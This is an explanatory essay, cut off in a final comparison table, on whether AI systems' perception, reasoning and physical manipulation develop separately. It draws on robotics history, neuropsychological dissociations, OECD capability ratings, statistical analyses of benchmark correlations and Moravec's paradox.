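# Perception, reasoning and manipulation in AI: whether they arrive separately, and what follows if they do

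## What the three capabilities are and what "arriving separately" means

Perception, reasoning and manipulation are three abilities that artificial intelligence (AI) systems have in very unequal amounts. A healthy adult has all three and uses them together. Making tea, for example, involves spotting the kettle, knowing that the water has to boil before it goes in the pot, and lifting the kettle without spilling. A chess program can plan better than any human player but has no way to see a board, and a factory arm can lift car doors without any representation of what a door is. A system's mix of abilities determines which jobs it can do and which harms it could cause. Anyone who forecasts a single date for "human-level AI" has assumed, usually without argument, that the abilities will arrive together.

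The word "manipulation" has two unrelated meanings in writing about AI. Roboticists use it to mean handling objects, while people who worry about propaganda and fraud use it to mean influencing people. "Physical manipulation" is the clear name for the first meaning. "Influence on people" covers the second, and "social manipulation" means influencing them dishonestly.

### Sense, plan, act

The three-way division comes from early robotics. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a range finder, which moved around a few rooms and pushed boxes. In each cycle of its software, one set of programs turned the camera image into logical statements about where the walls, doors and boxes were. A planner called STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, then searched for a sequence of actions leading from those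 statements to a goal. Each action was defined by the facts it required, the facts it made true and the facts it made false. Other programs drove the wheels. Roboticists came to call this arrangement "sense, plan, act".

Rodney Brooks at MIT objected to dividing a robot into perception, reasoning and manipulation. He argued from the mid-1980s that a robot that rebuilds its picture of the world before every move will be slow and fragile, and he built machines whose sensors drove their motors through layers of simple reflexes, with no central planner. Many current robot controllers are neural networks that take in camera images and put out motor commands, and they have no clear boundary between the three capabilities either. So the division is a poor guide to the parts inside a machine, but it works better as a list of things a system can or can't do.

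On that reading, perception is turning sensory input (images, video, sound, touch) into usable information about what is there. Reasoning is drawing conclusions and making plans from information already in usable form. Physical manipulation is moving and handling objects with a robot hand, arm or other machine. Influence on people is changing what they believe or do, by honest or dishonest means. The old scheme left it out because Shakey's tasks didn't involve persuading anyone.

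The boundaries between these capabilities are blurry. In a chart of yearly sales, seeing that a bar reaches the line marked 40 is perception and working out that sales doubled is reasoning, but a wrong answer to "did sales double?" could come from either. One way to tell is to type the chart's numbers into a table and ask again. If the system now answers correctly, its trouble was perception. However, whoever types the table chooses what goes in it, and a row labelled "growth: 100%" would give the system the answer it was supposed to work out.

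Clicking a button on a screen isn't physical manipulation, even though it may have large effects. The software only outputs a pair of coordinates, which takes no grip, force or balance. A robot finger pressing a lift button is physical manipulation. A click that starts a robot arm in a distant laboratory is harder to classify. The answer depends on whether the arm is counted as part of the system, because the software can't handle objects without it.

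Perception and physical manipulation overlap most in touch. Someone feeling for a key in a pocket has to move their fingers to sense it and use what they feel to guide the movement, so no substitution test will cleanly separate the two abilities.

Influencing people can overlap with reasoning. Suppose a system finds a correct proof that changes a mathematician's mind. Finding the proof is reasoning, and changing her mind is influence. Each can happen without the other, because people sometimes reject sound arguments and accept bad ones.

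### Narrow, general, jagged

A narrow system does one kind of task that its developers built it for, and it can be very good at that task. A general system handles many kinds, including ones nobody specially built it for.

A capability profile is a system's measured level on each of several abilities, and the capability floor is its level on the weakest of them. A profile is jagged when its highs and lows differ markedly from those of people. Unevenness alone does not make a profile jagged, because human abilities are uneven too. Most adults recognise faces far better than they multiply four-digit numbers. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularised the image of a "jagged frontier" in 2023, and some researchers now summarise the spread of a profile in a single jaggedness index.

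### Dates, training, use

"The capabilities arrive separately" can mean that they arrive at different times, for example that perception passes some mark years before physical manipulation does. It can also mean that developers can train one ability without also producing the others, or that a system with only one of the abilities is worth deploying. People confuse these claims, even though real systems satisfy one while failing another.

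RT-2, a robot controller that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, began as a model trained on images and text from the web. Its developers then trained it further to output arm movements. RT-2 therefore acquired perception before manipulation, but its developers didn't train manipulation separately, and its success with unfamiliar objects relied on the earlier training.

Capabilities can also be trained separately but arrive at about the same time. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an image-labelling network with an error rate of 4.94% on a standard test, just under the 5.1% estimated for a human labeller. That October, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the professional player Fan Hui five games to nil. Separate teams had trained the two systems, though AlphaGo borrowed its network design from image recognition.

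Capabilities trained separately aren't necessarily useful separately. OpenAI's Dactyl, from 2018, was a robot hand that turned a lettered block to requested orientations. The developers trained the finger control in simulation, where the program received the block's position as a number, and trained a second network to estimate that position from camera images. Without the camera network or some other tracker, the finger control can't turn a real block, because it has no information about where the block is. A firm can also use just one capability of a jointly trained model, for example by buying a general model trained on text and pictures together and using it only to read invoices.

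### One patient or two

To decide whether two abilities, A and B, are separate, neuropsychologists look for people with brain damage who have lost one but kept the other. A case of A without B is a single dissociation, and adding a case of B without A makes it a double dissociation.

Their classic example concerns vision. In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as D.F. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported in 1991 that she did badly when asked to show the angle of a slot by holding a card at the same angle, but could post the card through the slot almost as well as people with no injury. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the upper rear part of the brain, have roughly the opposite trouble. The patients Marie-Thérèse Perenin and Alain Vighetto described in 1988 recognised objects but reached to the wrong place and turned the hand wrongly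 at a slot. Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for recognition and another for guiding action.

The second group of patients matters because D.F.'s case alone leaves open a simpler explanation. Matching an angle might be harder than posting a card, and a damaged visual system might lose the harder abilities first.

Suppose one resource, of which a system has amount *x*, drives both abilities, so that its score on task A is *f(x)* and its score on task B is *g(x)*, and neither score ever falls as *x* rises. A single dissociation is then unsurprising, because if A is easy, a modest *x* gives a high *f(x)* and a low *g(x)*. Now take two systems, with amounts *x₁* and *x₂*, and suppose the first is better at A. Then *f(x₁) > f(x₂)*, which requires *x₁ > x₂*, so *g(x₁)* is at least as large as *g(x₂)*. If the second system is in fact better at B, one resource won't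 explain the results.

The proof assumes that the same *f* and *g* hold for both systems. The visual case is also disputed. Thomas Schenk argued in 2012 that D.F.'s grasping depended on touching the object at the end of each reach. Optic ataxia is also usually worst towards the edge of vision, so the two kinds of patient don't have exactly opposite impairments.

In AI, double dissociations are easy to produce. A chess program and a face recogniser form one, because each does a task the other can't. This shows that developers can build the two abilities separately, at least for those tasks. It doesn't show that a general model separates seeing from reasoning internally, or when either ability arrived. The more interesting claims about current systems tend to be single dissociations, such as "this model reasons well and sees badly", but the tests of seeing may have been harder. Moravec's paradox,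 the observation that machines mastered adult puzzles sooner than toddlers' skills, has the same problem until someone explains how to compare the difficulty of a puzzle with that of a skill.

### Arrived by what standard?

The date a capability arrives depends on the standard it has to meet. Common standards are a single successful demonstration with the developers standing by, the level of an average adult, the level of an expert, and use that is reliable and cheap enough to pay for itself. A capability can meet one of these decades before another. In 1995 a car from Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove to Denmark, steering itself for about 95% of the way, but Waymo didn't open fully driverless taxi rides to the general public in Phoenix until 2020.

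Changing the standard for when a capability counts as having arrived can also reverse the order. If the standard is paid factory work, manipulation came before perception. Unimate, the first industrial robot, began lifting hot castings along a fixed path at a General Motors plant in 1961, while cameras that could tell one part from another reached factories around the end of the 1970s. But vision is ahead if the standard is near human breadth, with unfamiliar objects in changing light.

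That last judgement roughly matches that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA school tests. In June 2025 it published nine scales for rating AI against human abilities. Each has five levels, from problems solved long ago (level 1) to AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability (level 5). A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems in each field as of November 2024, whatever their type.

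| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Systems that the OECD had in view |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, at the lower edge of the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program; typical language models are at 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
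| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised computer-vision applications |
| Manipulation (physical) | 2 | Robot arms in highly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation |

For vision, level 3 means coping with some variation in lighting and in the look of objects, as the cameras and software of a high-end autonomous vehicle do. Level 4 requires coping with large variation and improving from feedback. For problem solving, level 2 covers problems already stated in a discipline's own terms, and level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language. For physical manipulation, level 2 is picking toy blocks off a table and putting them in a container, level 3 is setting the table for a meal, level 4 is unloading a dishwasher, and level 5 is helping a person dress.

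Whether the abilities appear to have arrived separately on these scales depends on the level chosen as the threshold. By November 2024, all nine had reached level 2, so no order is visible there. Vision had also reached level 3, but problem solving and physical manipulation had not. None had reached level 4. The result also depends on the OECD's standard, which requires robust and reliable performance rather than a demonstration. The OECD's experts found three vision applications at level 4 in a sample of 120. They also credited language models with some level 3 problem solving, but kept the rating at 2 because the models were too prone to hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. If demonstration were enough, vision and problem solving would both reach level 3, and only physical manipulation would remain below it.

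The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the gap between vision at level 3 and manipulation at level 2 is not a measured distance. The planning systems behind the problem-solving rating, for example, are superhuman at logistics but are rated one level below vision systems that fall short of ordinary eyesight. The physical manipulation scale has a deeper problem. The OECD defines that ability to include the perception that guides a movement and the thinking that plans it, so a robot with poor vision scores badly at manipulation, and part of the lag comes from the definition. The manipulation rating also rests on less evidence. It uses 11 benchmark tasks, none of which comprehensively covers levels 4 and 5. For vision, the experts had the 120 applications plus judgements on 32 component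 abilities, which they took from the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT.

Two systems can also be rated at the same level when each is stronger where the other is weaker, a pattern called a double dissociation. GPT-4o and AIBO both rate 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body and limited social perception, while AIBO has a body and basic social perception but is much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

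These ratings are old by the standards of the field. The problem-solving ratings go no further than the preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, so they exclude later reasoning models. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, but no revised ratings seem to have appeared. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a September report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, still describes the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The 2024 levels are therefore not a reliable description of today's models, but they are still a good example of how the bar set for each capability affects the order in which the capabilities appear to arrive.

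In May 2026, the OECD published a measure that applies the scales to jobs. It calculates the gap between AI's capabilities in the nine domains and what each occupation requires, with a smaller gap meaning higher potential exposure to AI (OECD, 2026). According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), the measure covers roughly 900 occupations, and the gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production work and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD presents these figures as potential exposure and says actual job losses depend on cost, regulation and many other factors.

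The gap between what AI can do and what the job requires is small for production work, even though factory jobs are physical and manipulation is one of AI's lower-rated abilities. The likely reason is that factories standardise their objects and surroundings, so level 2 handling is often enough. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* is consistent with this, reporting larger gaps for occupations that rely on non-standardised physical activity. A capability can be worth deploying long before it reaches an adult's level, and where AI has only some of the abilities a job needs, the OECD sees room for workers to supply the others. However, an occupation's total gap doesn't show which abilities AI has and which it lacks. A data entry clerk and a warehouse worker may both be highly exposed, the clerk to language systems and the warehouse worker to robots with cameras.

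### The eight combinations

Three abilities, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and real machines fill all eight if the bar is low enough. In the table below, an ability counts as present if the machine competently performs at least one real task with it. Traces don't count, so Unimate's joint position sensors and AutoStore's robots' tracking of their place on their rails don't qualify as perception, since neither machine recognises anything. The last row is the most sensitive to the bar. Shakey would qualify as early as 1972 if a demonstration were enough, but at level 5 of the OECD's scales, which the OECD offers as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, the row was empty in November 2024. ELIZA, in the first row, had none of the three abilities and still had some influence on people.

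| Perception | Reasoning | Physical manipulation | Real system | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | ELIZA (1966) | Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot matched keywords in typed text and returned scripted replies; some users confided in it |
| Yes | No | No | DeepFace (2014) | Facebook's network judged whether two photographs showed the same face |
| No | Yes | No | AlphaZero (2017) | Plays chess, shogi and Go from positions supplied as data |
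| No | No | Yes | Unimate (1961) | Lifted hot castings along a fixed path |
| Yes | Yes | No | GPT-4o (2024) | Answers questions about images, sound and text; has no body |
| Yes | No | Yes | Dactyl (2018) | Turned a block in a robot hand, using cameras, towards orientations that people chose |
| No | Yes | Yes | AutoStore (warehouse system) | Software plans which robots fetch which bins; the robots lift them from recorded positions |
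| Yes | Yes | Yes | Gemini Robotics (2025) | Google DeepMind's model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, works out steps and moves robot arms |

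## Whether test scores show one general ability or several

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In published score tables, a model that beats its rivals on one benchmark usually beats them on the others too. This is the main statistical evidence against perception and reasoning arriving separately, because if they did, one would expect some models to do well on picture tests and badly on science questions, and others to do the opposite.

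High correlations between test scores are evidence against abilities that improve independently of each other, but they are compatible with one ability lagging behind another by a long and steady margin. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the models that score above average on one test also score above average on another. It does not depend on the averages themselves. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on pictures than on science, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but picture-reading would still reach any given score later than science did.

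### A general factor from two tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. Principal component analysis is a common way to measure how much of the variation in scores one dimension can account for. The calculation is easiest to follow with two tests and four invented models.

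| Model | Science score | Chart score | Science, standardised | Charts, standardised | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −2.68 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.89 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 | 0 |

The first step puts the tests on one scale by subtracting each test's mean from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The results are called z-scores. The second step finds the weighted sum of z-scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. With two positively correlated tests, this is always the plain sum. The second component is the remaining combination that varies most, which here is the difference. Because these two tests correlate at 0.8, the sum has a variance of 3.6 and the difference has a variance of 0.4, so the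 first component accounts for 90% of the total.

That would normally count as a strong general factor. Yet B is better than C at charts and C is better than B at science, and no single resource can produce that crossing pattern unless the scores are noisy. B and C both have a value of zero on the general factor, so the differences between them are all in the remaining 10%. If a score of 40 counts as arrival and the models came out in alphabetical order, the two abilities also arrived at different times, science with B and chart-reading only with D.

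With more tests there is a handy formula. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

When four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first component accounts for 92.5% of the variance. When tests are unrelated, every component accounts for an equal share, which is 25% with four tests and about 8% with twelve. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share.

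### How strong the factor is in real models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models' test scores. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Most were small by the standards of leading laboratories, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Each model had scores on 12 text tests covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.73, whereas people's scores on a wide range of mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

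Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities beneath the general one. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and the version that fitted acceptably had one general factor plus a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Principal component analysis would give a higher figure on the same data, at least 75% by the formula above, because it doesn't first separate out a knowledge factor.

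Some of that strength comes from the choice of tests. The three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the factor. Their result is good evidence that models that are better at one kind of text question are also better at others, but it is not evidence about their visual perception.

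*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three factors rather than one. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because its "comprehension" factor correlated with the other two, language modelling and reasoning, at 0.43 and 0.51, and correlated factors can be summarised by a general one. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was also below the usual standard.

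A general factor need not be an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, suggests that the factor largely stands in for model size. The mean correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that parameter count predicted, so size explains some of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. When Kearns added size to the factor model, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced one dominant factor with 72%. But a version without size gave nearly the same split (41% and 37%) once Kearns had transformed the scores to allow for their flattening near zero and 100%, so the transformation may account for most of the change.

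Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each of a smaller set of harder benchmarks and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. If mathematics and coding were unrelated abilities, the second figure should be far lower than the first. However, the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for vision, and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

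A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, does include vision. It applies principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and it estimates each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component explains about half the variance. Its listed weights are all positive and similar in size, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions.

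The second component is only borderline significant, but it bears more directly on whether abilities arrive separately. Its large positive weights are on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself: simulated office jobs (0.42), operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and building factories in the video game Factorio (0.33). Its large negative weights are on questions about videos (−0.35), predicting where a ball will fall in a picture (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models at the positive end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five at the negative end were all from OpenAI, which explains the title.

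Models of similar overall strength therefore differ in a measurable way, but this difference doesn't separate perception from reasoning, because pictures and advanced mathematics are on the same side of it. The computer-operation tests make the two even harder to separate, since a model that works from screenshots has to see the screen.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers invest in them all at once because customers want them all.

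The two worlds differ in what happens to abilities that a developer doesn't train for. In the deep world, a model trained only for coding would also get better at reading charts, and its score on a test unlike anything in its training would follow the general trend. In the contingent world, its chart-reading would not improve until somebody paid to train it, and an otherwise strong model could do badly on the unfamiliar test. Abilities could therefore arrive separately in the contingent world, in an order that depends on what developers fund.

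Correlations between test scores can't by themselves show whether models have one general ability or several, because developers seldom leave any important skill out of training. If a company ran ten unrelated training programmes, each with its own test, and doubled every programme's budget each year, every new model would beat the previous one on all ten tests. Principal component analysis would then find a strong general factor even though progress in one programme never helped another. Model size could have a similar effect if larger models simply learn more of everything their developers train them on.

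Godfrey Thomson proposed an intermediate possibility in 1916. Suppose that a mind, or a network, contains many small independent abilities, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests will then correlate because their selections overlap. If one test uses a proportion *p* of the abilities and another uses a proportion *q*, the expected correlation is √(*pq*), so it is 0.5 for two tests that each use half of them. Improving the abilities used in one test also helps with the other, even though there is no general ability. For AI, this would mean that training on one task also improves performance on similar tasks, with smaller gains on less similar ones.

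The history of AI has examples for both sides. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, whereas early large language models learned from loosely selected web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. It puts more weight on the large sums that developers spend on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be hard to explain if general improvement made that material unnecessary. Even this is inconclusive, since coding exercises might also improve a model's planning.

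A direct check would be to see whether scores on a test of something unusual follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tests are unusual. Any search for exceptions would also be biased, because benchmarks that leading models fail attract more attention than those they pass. A stronger test would be to train or remove one ability and then measure the others.

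### Whether the factor is weakening

If developers are starting to specialise, the general factor should shrink over time. Krakauer (2026) claims in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this is happening. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems, and analysed four periods separately.

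| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every laboratory following the same recipe at the time, which was to train larger networks on more data. The fall came with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which score higher on mathematics without a matching gain in general knowledge.

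The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. Their scores can differ in only three independent ways, so the analysis can't find more than three components, however varied the models are. By a rough calculation, if four models had purely random scores on four tests, the first component would explain 60 to 65% of the variance on average. Krakauer himself says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

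His comparison of the two middle periods is more reliable. It has seven models in each period and adds a fifth benchmark of hard science questions. The first component falls from 92% to 77% between the two periods. But the best models also came close to full marks on the easier tests in those months. Once every model scores around 95% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are mostly luck, so they correlate only weakly with scores on other tests. Some of the decline may therefore come from tests that had become too easy rather than from specialised models.

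Krakauer also reports that after he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and he takes this to mean that strength in one area comes at the expense of another. Most of this pattern is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. His five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones on others. For *K* tests with equally variable remainders, the average correlation has to be −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated may still be informative. These are competition mathematics with hard science, and school arithmetic with programming.

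Test scores correlate in any table that pools old and new models, because newer models generally do better on all the tests. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, two models that almost any test would put in the same order. Krakauer measured the effect of pooling by estimating how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date and subtracting that trend. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%. Pooling had noticeably inflated the factor, but most of it remained, and models that were good for their date on one test tended to be good for their date on the rest.

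### Four axes instead of one

Comparing models only with each other hides how strange their mix of abilities is. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy but score near chance on graduate science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and struggle with the puzzles. Because each group does better than the other on one kind of test (a double dissociation), a single scale of ability can't place both groups correctly on both.

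A statistical model from September 2026 deals with this by giving every test-taker, human or machine, four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four positive weights, which set how much each ability counts. The expected score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *S*(*w₁a₁* + *w₂a₂* + *w₃a₃* + *w₄a₄* − *d*),

where the *a*'s are the test-taker's abilities, the *w*'s are the weights, *d* is the difficulty, *c* is the score from pure guessing, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fit includes nine levels of human test-taker, from the average person to committees of experts. Its builders named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

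| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI); predicting a falling ball from a picture | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics; research mathematics | Above all nine human levels |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks; paid freelance projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
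| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the leading models |

The same systems are ahead of experts in one area and behind them in another, which looks much more like separate arrival than the one-factor results do. The lead in science should be given less weight, because the tests reward recall across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, specialists with doctorates averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%, but it would be odd to conclude that the model is twice as good at chemistry.

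No axis measures perception alone. The falling-ball test is visual, but the puzzles on the same axis are coloured grids, which people see as pictures and language models often receive as rows of digits. A low score on that axis could come from poor sight or poor reasoning.

The bigger weakness is that the data is sparse. Only 6% of the table is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores, from which four abilities must be estimated. With no further assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. The builders got a consistent set only after requiring that experts be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and nudging the estimates for each new release in a model family above those for the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human levels in different places, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.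 The four-axis version does predict held-back scores far better than a one-axis version, which is evidence for more than one dimension but doesn't establish that these four are the right ones.

The formula adds abilities together, so a great strength can make up for a great weakness. Suppose a task depends equally on seeing and reasoning, and a system has +4 for reasoning and −4 for seeing. The sum is zero, which the S-shaped curve turns into an expected score of 50%. If the task needs both abilities, a more sensible rule is to put each through its own curve and multiply the results. That gives 0.98 for reasoning times 0.02 for seeing, or about 2%. The builders tried this rule, but the calculation never converged on an answer. A compromise between the two rules worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

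This failure leaves open whether one missing ability ruins a task or strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The table is sparse and contains few systems that are excellent at one ability and very poor at another, which are the cases that would distinguish the two rules. Which rule holds matters a great deal for anyone judging what a lopsided system could do.

### One number for unevenness

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a jaggedness index, which instead measures the unevenness itself. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the resulting z-score at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. The index is the standard deviation of these z-scores across tasks, so it is zero for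 a system whose z-score is the same on every task.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. On a 15-question mathematics competition, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model's 41% gives a z-score of −1.02. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores, which for two tests is half the gap between them, here 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and the index is 0.91.

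The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while the index fell by about 0.6, so the newer model's scores on these tests are both higher and more even. Morris and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration of the method, and the numbers can't support more than that. One reason is that the tests limit how high a model can score. A perfect mathematics score is a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close to it, so almost all further improvement had to come from the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, whatever its other abilities. The two human averages also come from different groups, because the people who enter the mathematics competition are strong mathematics students.

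A third test could reverse the result. Suppose it required picking up and folding clothes, and both models scored the lower limit of −3 because neither had a body. The index would then be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would count as more jagged because its other two scores would be further from −3.

That test has to be invented because the score tables contain almost no robotics. Ilić and Gignac used text questions, Krakauer's core tests were questions and short programs, and the closest thing to handling objects in Epoch AI's highest-weighted benchmarks is a factory in a video game. Adding a few robot tests wouldn't fix this. If every language model scores zero on folding clothes, the scores have no variance, so principal component analysis can't show whether that ability is related to the others. A useful table would need many systems that can both answer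 science questions and control a robot arm. Until such a table exists, the general factor describes work with text, code and images on a screen.

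## Whether seeing lags behind reasoning, and why

Even in on-screen work, sight often looks like the weak part of a general model. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a typical example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She said that some of the best models of 2024 got about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions right, but struggled to tell whether the lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She thought her three-year-old could probably do the line task within a year.

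### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed this pattern long before language models existed. In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has worked on the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement for around a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, seeing feels effortless because so much of the brain does it outside awareness, and reasoning feels hard because people aren't yet very good at it. An engineer therefore has far more to copy for vision than for checkers. Moravec still expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

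The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested the claim. A proper test would rate how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then check whether the tasks that are harder for one are easier for the other. The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. Countless tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody writes about them. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, and serious researchers mostly don't work on them. That leaves tasks like football, which people find easy and robots can't yet do, and tasks like searching the web, which machines find easy and people find hard. Anyone who looks only at those will see a strong negative relationship, whatever the pattern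 across all tasks.

This is a good objection to the paradox as a general rule, but it doesn't refute particular comparisons. In 1988 programs did play checkers better than most people, and no program could reliably find a cup on a cluttered table. The objection is that such cases don't show that engineers will also fail to reproduce the next toddler skill they try.

Narayanan also disputes the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, the planner in Shakey, which work when someone has specified all the rules but fail in open-ended settings. Reasoning in those settings takes common sense, which supporters of the paradox list among the things that are hard for machines. The paradox also provided no way to predict when vision would improve. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers ran neural networks on graphics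 chips, although most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s. Moravec might reply that his account implies vision needed cheap computing power. But accepting that reply means giving up the prediction most people take from him, that seeing will remain harder than thinking.

### Rival explanations

Another possible explanation is that models learn what their training data contains. The web holds a lot of written argument, but photo captions seldom record how many eggs are in the tray or where two wires cross. Toner suggests other reasons for uneven progress. Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a reward for success, works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding but not business strategy. Some jobs also depend on context that nobody can paste into a model. Her example is a colleague who manages research finances through several awkward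 university portals, partly by knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Finally, some uses are adversarial, meaning somebody is trying to make the system fail, as in military work or anything exposed to the open web.

| Explanation | What should lag | What it implies for counting objects in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Old skills, such as seeing and moving | Little lag for exact counting, which depends on recently invented number words |
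| Training data | Whatever text and captions seldom record | A lag that shrinks once developers collect or generate examples |
| Ease of checking | Work with no quick test of success | No lag, because the answer is a number |
| Context | Work whose facts are scattered or unwritten | No lag, because the picture contains everything needed |
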